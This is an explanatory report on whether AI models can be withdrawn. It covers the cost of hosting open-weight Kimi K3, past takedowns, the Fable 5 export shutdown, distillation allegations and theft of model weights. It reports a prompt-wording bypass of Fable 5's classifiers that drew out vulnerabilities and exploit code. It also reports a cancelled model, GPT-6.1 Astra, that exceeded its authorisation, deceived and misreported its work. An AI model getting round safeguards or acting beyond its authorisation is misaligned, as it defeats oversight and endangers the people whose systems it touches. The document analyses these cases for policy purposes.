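K3 is too big for almost anyone to run at home. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, one of the main programs for running models, explains that K3 barely fits on a single Nvidia DGX B300, a server with eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A server with eight of the slightly older B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of chip memory, about 25 gigabytes less than the weights need, so K3 requires two such servers.

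Umans found that its first working setup, two servers with sixteen B200 chips in total, could safely handle only two long sessions at a time. Northflank (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to customers. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the price of entry at 2 million, presumably in yuan, which would be a little under $300,000.

Most people who use K3 therefore use a copy hosted by another company, which can stop offering it within hours. If the main hosts dropped K3, most use of it would probably end, even if thousands of people kept the weights. Someone who has the weights but no server to run them on is in a similar position to the Shenyang factory when it could build a fighter's airframe but not a reliable engine.

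People can run smaller models on their own computers, without a hosting company that could stop them. Willison, for example, has run models of 30 billion and 106 billion parameters on his laptop.

This control is weaker than it appears from the hardware figures, because people can rent machines. The day after the release, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 rented H100 chips, an older type that the official instructions did not list as suitable, for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Companies that rent out bare machines, unlike those that sell access to K3, often don't know whether their customers are running it.

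Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run K3. Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* page reports that the 1-bit version ran on four B200 chips, a quarter as many as the full model needs. This version is also the same size as an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which one developer ran on two Mac desktop computers costing about $10,000 each. K3 would be slower on the same machines because it uses 104 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, compared with 32 billion for the older model. Still, a hobbyist with $20,000 who can accept slow output is close to being able to run some version of K3, and hardware will probably get cheaper.

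The hosts are also in different countries. An American order could stop Fireworks or Baseten, but only a Chinese order could stop Alibaba.

### Three earlier takedowns

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights as a torrent. Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub removed a program that helped people get the files. But the torrent kept working, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it, so there was little point in trying to remove copies of the first.

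Microsoft acted faster with WizardLM-2, withdrawing it about a day after a team at the company published it in April 2024. The team said it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and put them back on Hugging Face, and commercial hosts later offered the largest version. The new copies were legal because Microsoft had released the model under Apache 2.0, which allows redistribution.

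Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, lasted much longer on its original page. The American company Runway published it in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face that same day to take it down but soon dropped the request. Runway removed the model in August 2024 without publicly saying why. Many programs had been fetching the weights from that address and stopped working until somebody changed a line of code. Copies of the model were available on Hugging Face within days, and other sites had them too.

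All three models remained easy to find, but they were also popular, which is why people remember the takedowns. If a developer removed an obscure model, it may well have vanished without anyone writing about it. These cases are therefore good evidence about models like K3, but not about takedowns in general.

NTIA points out that researchers mostly study models after their release, so the evidence that would justify withdrawing the weights may arrive when many people already have them. Microsoft's team noticed the problem with WizardLM-2 within a day, but only because the problem was a missed step on the team's own list.

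### When nearly everyone deletes

A takedown rarely gets rid of every copy, because everyone who holds the weights has to delete them. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a model's weights and that each of them, independently, has a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting the file when asked. The chance that all of them do so is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 63 per cent that at least one copy survives.

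The result depends heavily on the number of holders:

| People who hold the file | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,700 | 98% |

The chance that at least one of 1,000 holders keeps the file falls to 1 per cent only if each holder has a 99.999 per cent chance of deleting it. Even 99.9 per cent is very optimistic. Car makers know who owns most of their cars and offer free repairs, yet the share they get back in a recall is well below that.

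The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they would not. A frightening news story might persuade almost everyone to delete the file, while an unpopular order might make many keep it out of spite. Still, the file survives if even one of the 1,000 people is determined to keep a copy.

A surviving copy does no harm on a forgotten disk, but if its owner shares it, the model can be back in circulation very quickly. Suppose each transfer takes three and a half hours, as it would for K3 on a gigabit line, and everyone who has the file keeps passing it to one new person at a time. The number of copies doubles with each round, so a single copy becomes more than 1,000 after ten rounds, or 35 hours.

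The Soviet Union's missile licensees could not have done anything like this. If eight of the nine had stopped production, the ninth could have kept making missiles, but it could not have rebuilt the other eight factories by the end of the next day.

### A weight file and a production line

The Soviet Union needed thousands of people and several years to transfer its technology to China, whereas K3's weights fit on one large hard disk.

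A copy of K3 also stays the same if nobody opens it for a year, as long as the disk works. By Benkard's estimate, Lockheed kept only 61 per cent of its production experience after a year without building an airliner. The software needed to run K3 requires more attention. When K3 came out, vLLM could offer it only as a ready-made package of programs, some of them unfinished, because the model depended on so many new parts. Somebody will have to keep such programs working on future machines, or save the old machines along with the file. Either option is much less trouble than keeping a factory's workforce together.

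But K3's holders get less know-how than India got from Canada, because running a model does not teach anyone to train the next one. Moonshot did publish a technical report and some of its training software, which gives other developers more help than the weights alone would.

Some groups train their own models from scratch to avoid depending on other developers'. To control every step, *Project Greenhouse* trained a model on public data, doing most of the work on only a handful of specialised processors. However, its model only ranks search results by relevance and is far more limited than K3.

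A weight file also becomes outdated faster than a rifle factory. Bulgaria was still selling versions of the Kalashnikov half a century after the rifle was designed. Moonshot released the weights of a better model, K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). K3 had been public for a little over three months by then. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now marks K3 as deprecated and suggests the newer model instead in its *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

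This gives the developer a weak form of the power Canada had over India, the power to withhold improvements. If Moonshot stopped publishing new weights, the people who had K3 would keep a model that fell further behind its rivals every month. For a business, that might be reason enough to switch. It is less reassuring to anyone worried that K3 could help someone do harm, because K3 can still do everything it could do in July. A takedown may achieve less as time passes, since removing an old model makes little difference once a stronger one is free to download.

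Ageing is also a problem when the developer finds a fault. The company behind a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a corrected version of an open-weight model helps only if users of the old one choose to switch, and nobody can make them. Artificial Analysis still lists eleven companies selling access to K3, although its replacement, K3.1 Pro, is available. Some of their customers may have tested their products on K3 and not want to retest them. If K3.1 Pro had fixed something dangerous, those customers would still be using the version without the fix.

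### What permanence is worth to users

Many users are drawn to published weights mainly because nobody can take the model back. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”* reports that on the day of the K3 release Ahmad, the founder of an AI infrastructure start-up, urged people to download a "local Fable 5" that nobody could ever take away. Less than a month earlier, users of the real Claude Fable 5 had got it back following the US government's order.

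Someone who has K3 on their own servers can keep using it if Moonshot raises its prices, goes bankrupt or falls under new export restrictions. States preferred production licences to finished weapons for much the same reason.

Publishing weights also has less obvious benefits. A hospital or bank can run the model without sending confidential records to another company, and people can use it where the internet connection is poor. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is often impossible with a hosted model because its owner has changed or retired it. Tse and colleagues list these advantages at length. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, but the advantages are real enough.

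Published weights come with a risk that the user has to manage alone. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be careful about models whose history they cannot fully examine, because "we might not know what's in there". A bank that builds its systems on K3 and later discovers a hidden fault can't count on the developer to repair its copy.

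Permanence also protects only those who keep the file and can run it. The programs that stopped working when Runway removed the freely available Stable Diffusion 1.5 had relied on someone else to store it. Similarly, a small company that uses K3 through a host can lose access overnight if the host drops the model. It is still better off than the customer of a model with only one supplier, because it can switch to one of the other ten hosts.

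## Withdrawing a hosted model

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, customers could not get the model anywhere else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access, but only with Anthropic's agreement, and no customer had a copy of the weights to run.

### What the host controls

A developer that keeps the weights can close an account, slow it down, or refuse requests from a particular country. It can sort customers only by what it knows about them, which is often little more than an email address, a payment card and an IP address.

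The developer can also filter requests and answers. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of harmful use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company can retrain and deploy a classifier without changing the model itself.

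The host decides which version of a model people get. It can replace the version in a chat app overnight, but businesses that build software on a model usually pick a dated version and expect to keep it until the developer retires it. The host can also keep records. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

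Agreements with cloud companies add another step. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it restored access on its own services first and promised that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

Developers now release models they might withhold without these controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, launched that September, as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against harmful use, which the company could not enforce on a downloaded copy.

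### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

US officials apparently asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before issuing an order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted these requests.

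The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter came with a threat of prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer against the government, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Both versions were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

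The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to suspend access for everyone to comply. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The new letter exempted organisations on an attached list, "Annex A" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's.

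The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. One likely reason is that Anthropic already knew who that version's users were. A host can easily check a customer against a list of organisations, but it cannot look up the citizenship of every chat user.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

### The bypass that prompted the order

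The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers worded their prompts so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary based on public reporting, describes concerns that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. It is hard to choose between these accounts without the Amazon report.

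Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the one demonstration of an attack. If Kimi K2.7 was available to download, as Moonshot's other recent models were, switching off Fable 5 could not have kept this particular ability from anyone.

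This is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. It does not show what a more determined attacker might have obtained through the same gap.

Anthropic argues that the gap was limited. Its classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful and those that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says the Amazon technique got past the margin and gave access to routine defensive work, but not to the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

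Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so a programmer trying to fix a bug may now get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the Amazon report, and Anthropic accepts that people will find others.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

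The letter gave the risk of "diversion" as its reason. Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carried a Reuters report. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, because the letter could name a risk without giving evidence for it.

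In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He attributed that kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is difficult to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, or the department may have thought that even very strong safeguards were too weak for this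 model.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It objected that this order followed no transparent legal process, and that a narrow bypass was a poor reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In the terms used here, this was a withdrawal, because no user held a copy. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because none can make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

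That is a strong objection, but Fable 5 was an unusual case. Anthropic had earlier argued that a Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, and it then sold the public Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. A gap in those safeguards could matter more than the same gap in GPT-5.5, because it would expose a more capable model. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), made the point more harshly. If you describe your product as a munition in every press release, he wrote, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

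Others suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

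### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security points out that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of physical goods to China, namely chips and chipmaking equipment.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

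The firm calls the order novel for several reasons. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It also treated use over a network as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Finally, the rule about military intelligence names particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner.

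The department might have argued that the models' answers were the export, since users receive those. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter's wording does not support this argument well. The letter named the two models but identified no controlled information in their answers. At most, it restricted access to answers that did not exist yet, and the department has said that potential access does not count as an export.

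Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Three days after the shutdown, Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority for it was plausible but the facts were unclear.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires, before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that no review by other agencies was necessary, because is-informed letters don't go through the same process as licence applications. This doesn't fully answer the question, which was about a separate duty in the act.

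One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, which has developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes its claim that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform".

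Legion also said that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The claim is striking because the model had been on sale for three days and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so the judge never had to assess the claim or decide whether the order was legal.

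The department has therefore kept its interpretation of the law without having to defend it, and there has been no ruling on it. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### What the shutdown could not reach

For 18 days the controls stopped all new public use of Fable 5, which blocked a great deal of ordinary work along with any harmful use. Mythos 5's partners lost two weeks of help finding and repairing flaws in their systems, and Axios notes that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

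The order came too late to affect what people had done with the models between Tuesday and Friday.

| What people had by 12 June | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 | Ended, then returned on 1 July |
| Access to Mythos 5 | Ended, then returned for listed US organisations from 26 June |
| Saved answers and code | Stayed with the users |
| Knowledge of software flaws the model had found | Stayed with whoever found them |
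| Knowledge of the bypass | Stayed with them too, but the new classifier made it nearly useless |

A foreign intelligence service that had used Fable 5 to find a flaw on Wednesday would still have known about it on Saturday. Anyone who had collected the model's answers to train a rival could also have kept them. Anthropic kept records for 30 days, which gave it some chance of finding out what users had obtained. Records from launch day would have lasted until about 9 July, so investigators could have searched all three days of use before access returned. Investigators who find a dangerous answer in such records can use them to work out whom to warn, although they cannot retract the answer.

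Shutting down a model doesn't reverse what it has already done elsewhere, either. If an AI agent has sent an email or deleted a database on a user's behalf, somebody has to deal with the consequences separately.

### Routine retirement

Developers often withdraw hosted models, mostly because newer ones are better or cheaper to run. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice so they can test a replacement, but the June order gave them none.

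OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, together with three other models. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o, Citing Safety Risks* reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it, though ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on newer models and was also worried about GPT-4o's flattering manner and the unhealthy attachments some users had formed to it. Some of these users posted in distress when OpenAI removed it. If OpenAI had published the weights, users could have kept running the model, including those OpenAI thought it was harming.

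The removal applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI left its service for software developers unchanged at the time, so a model retired from one product may still run in another.

A developer can also reverse a withdrawal, because it usually still has the model's weights after users lose access. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT once before, in August 2025, and restored it to paying customers within days after they complained. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

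### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that internal tests also found more deception than in the previous model. Ray reports that the model went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

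Jain's statement indicates that OpenAI did not pull GPT-6.1 Astra from the market, although some headlines could leave that impression. She distinguished between safety inside the company and the higher standard that applies "when we ship it to users", which the model had failed to meet. No customer lost access because the model had never been available to customers. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A few people outside the company may have used the newer model, since OpenAI sometimes gives outside testers early access, but Jain did not say whether any had.

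Because OpenAI cancelled the launch, no customers had saved the model's answers and no businesses had to move to another model. The company may still have kept GPT-6.1 Astra and continued using it internally. An unreleased model can also affect outsiders if it has access to the internet. The same Reuters report mentions an experimental OpenAI model that got into Australia's health system database.

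If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra and noticed the problem in November, it could still have switched the model off, which would not have been possible with the open-weight model it was preparing in July 2025 once that model was released. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark giving "This one can't be deprecated" as the reason for postponing the release to run more safety tests.

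### When the weights leave the server

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while it or its partners control every working copy. The developer can lose that control if someone steals a copy, or give up some of it by installing the model on a customer's own computers.

A thief has to transfer a very large file to steal a model, and defenders can watch for that. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits per second, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 13 days to copy, long enough for someone to notice. Rate limits help much less against an employee who can reach the disks, or a thief who compresses the model first.

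Some customers want the model on their own premises because their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. If a computer like that has no outside connection, the developer cannot switch the model off remotely and has to ask the customer to do it, much as Arm had to ask Nuvia to destroy its chip designs. The developer does know whom to ask, and an agreement can require the customer to delete the weights on request.

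That arrangement also depends on everyone who works for the customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral could presumably have ended the customer's access, but by then strangers were already downloading the file.

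## Capabilities copied without the weights

When Miqu leaked, Mistral lost control of a copy of the model's weights. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It can train its own model on the original model's answers, or work out how to train something similar, helped by published papers or just by knowing that somebody has succeeded.

### How distillation works

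A company that wants to distil a strong model, which researchers call the teacher, needs a model of its own to start from, the student. It sends the teacher a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to make those answers more probable. The training objective fits on one line:

minimise L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, θ is the student's weights, and p is the probability that the student would write exactly that answer. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, so log p is a sum with one term for each token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to L. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds 0.69. The company's computers repeatedly adjust θ to reduce L, and nobody involved needs to understand how the teacher arrived at its answers.

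The last step is to test the student on questions outside the saved set. DeepSeek published results from such a test in its 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by a version of R1. One student with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved only 47 per cent. At least in mathematics, training a small model on a good reasoner's answers worked far better than having it learn by trial and error.

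Distillation can also work poorly. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but further tests showed that these student models had picked up ChatGPT's style much more than its accuracy, especially on tasks that the saved answers rarely covered. The researchers also started with weaker student models than DeepSeek did.

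The teacher model gives a probability to every possible next token, but its answer shows only the tokens it picked. MindStudio, a software company, uses "distillation" only for training that matches all those probabilities, which commercial services generally don't reveal. Most people also use the word for training on the answers alone.

The teacher's reasoning may also be missing, because many developers hide it or show only a summary. According to a Jamestown Foundation analysis of Chinese research, copiers want it so much because step-by-step reasoning greatly improves performance in mathematics, logic and coding, and is among the most expensive abilities to develop.

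A student doesn't receive the teacher's training data or code either, or the classifiers that guard it.

### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 700 exchanges per account on average, so a single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the developers allegedly gained access through resellers that run thousands of accounts at once and replace any that Anthropic bans.

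MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic linked it to the traffic by examining technical records and comparing the traffic's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Details attached to other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Similar details led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek, whose accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services.

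Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them without the records. The company also had a policy to promote, since it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three accused companies seems to have answered the February allegations in detail.

In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, including the original three.

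| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
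| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total |

The periods in the table differ too much to allow a ranking of the developers. Some of the traffic also had other purposes. Zhipu, for example, used Claude to grade and tidy its training data. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

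Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot reportedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way over one ten-day period. If the allegation is true, some people who thought they were testing Kimi were testing Claude.

Even 23 million exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, would come to only 46 billion tokens, about 0.3 per cent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot says it trained the first Kimi K2. But the final stages of training use much less data and have a large effect on how a model reasons and uses tools. DeepSeek's student models, for example, improved greatly with 800,000 examples.

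### Did Moonshot build Kimi K3 from Fable?

On 22 July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot launched K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it "a heist", but neither official published any evidence.

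*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected to the claims, pointing out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Some called the accusation political. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", counting from Fable's release on 1 July.

Xian left out Fable's first release, which lasted from 9 to 12 June, when the US government's order shut the model down. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 or 17 July, depending on the time zone, so the company could have used Fable for about 18 days in all before the launch.

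Nobody trains a model of K3's size from scratch in that time, so Fable cannot have been the foundation of K3, but Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers late in training. A prepared company can switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic reported that Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day from May to July. At that rate, 18 days would yield 4.5 million, although answers collected in mid-July would have come too late to be much use.

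People were suspicious of K3 partly because of its quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares K3's launch with R1's, places K3 very near the frontier. K3 came second to Fable 5 on one test of office work and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on another.

The jump looks less mysterious on a broader measure. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. K3 scored 157.4, about six points above Kimi K2.6. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all have models at about 155, and judging by the dates in their names, some of these came out within seven weeks of K3. K3 was therefore somewhat ahead of a group of Chinese models that were all improving quickly. It was also much larger than K2.6, and size alone would lead us to expect a better model.

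This is a reason to doubt that Moonshot needed Fable, but not that it used distillation. Anthropic has also accused all three of those rivals of distilling Claude, so the Chinese trend may be partly due to American models.

K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics are only weak evidence against Fable as a source. Fable's classifiers block many cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to collect Fable's cyber skills, gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards. A model trained on Fable's outputs might therefore write excellent business plans and still be mediocre at finding software flaws. The mathematics test is too easy to settle the question. In the same paper that lists the ECI scores, K3 solved 28 of 30 competition problems, as many as K2.6, while several models with lower ECI scores solved 29.

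Moonshot's defenders can also point to its research, which shows that the company has people who can design a new model. It has published methods of its own, including Kimi Delta Attention, a way for a model to keep track of earlier text. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers in Europe, studies and extends that method. But a company can train an original design on somebody else's answers, so this research doesn't show where Moonshot's training data came from.

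Anthropic's September report is the best reason to doubt the White House's version. In it, two months after Kratsios's accusation, Anthropic described the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and mentioned attempts on Fable only in Zhipu's case. Anthropic has the records of who used Fable, its best public model, and had a strong reason to publish proof that Moonshot copied it. It may have been holding evidence back, or it may not have traced all the accounts. Most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, and Anthropic did not name the models that received the rest.

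### What has come out since

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It described an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, first observed in the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company gave no hard evidence for the link. If the campaign began in July, it was also rather late to contribute much to K3.

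Eight outside researchers showed in a paper called "Stolen Thoughts" that they could recover hidden reasoning from leading American models. They then questioned Chinese models for signs that their developers had done the same. One of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that the models' behaviour was consistent with distillation but that there was "no proof". Training on web pages that contain other models' answers could produce similar behaviour.

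In November, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and that recent models from Google and Meta were attractive substitutes (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). This is the most telling report, because the source had no obvious reason to support Anthropic's case and the safeguards would hardly slow a company that wasn't distilling. But the source was anonymous and Moonshot did not immediately comment, so this is not proof either.

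The evidence as a whole makes it fairly likely that Moonshot trained on answers from American models. The claim that it trained K3 on answers from Fable is still an allegation.

### Learning from papers and from proof that it works

A developer doesn't have to train on another model's answers if it can find another way to develop the same ability. DeepSeek's work on R1 is a well-documented example, although it is nearly two years old.

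In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI announced that the model's results improved with more time to think and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI kept the training method and the model's full reasoning private, but other laboratories now knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

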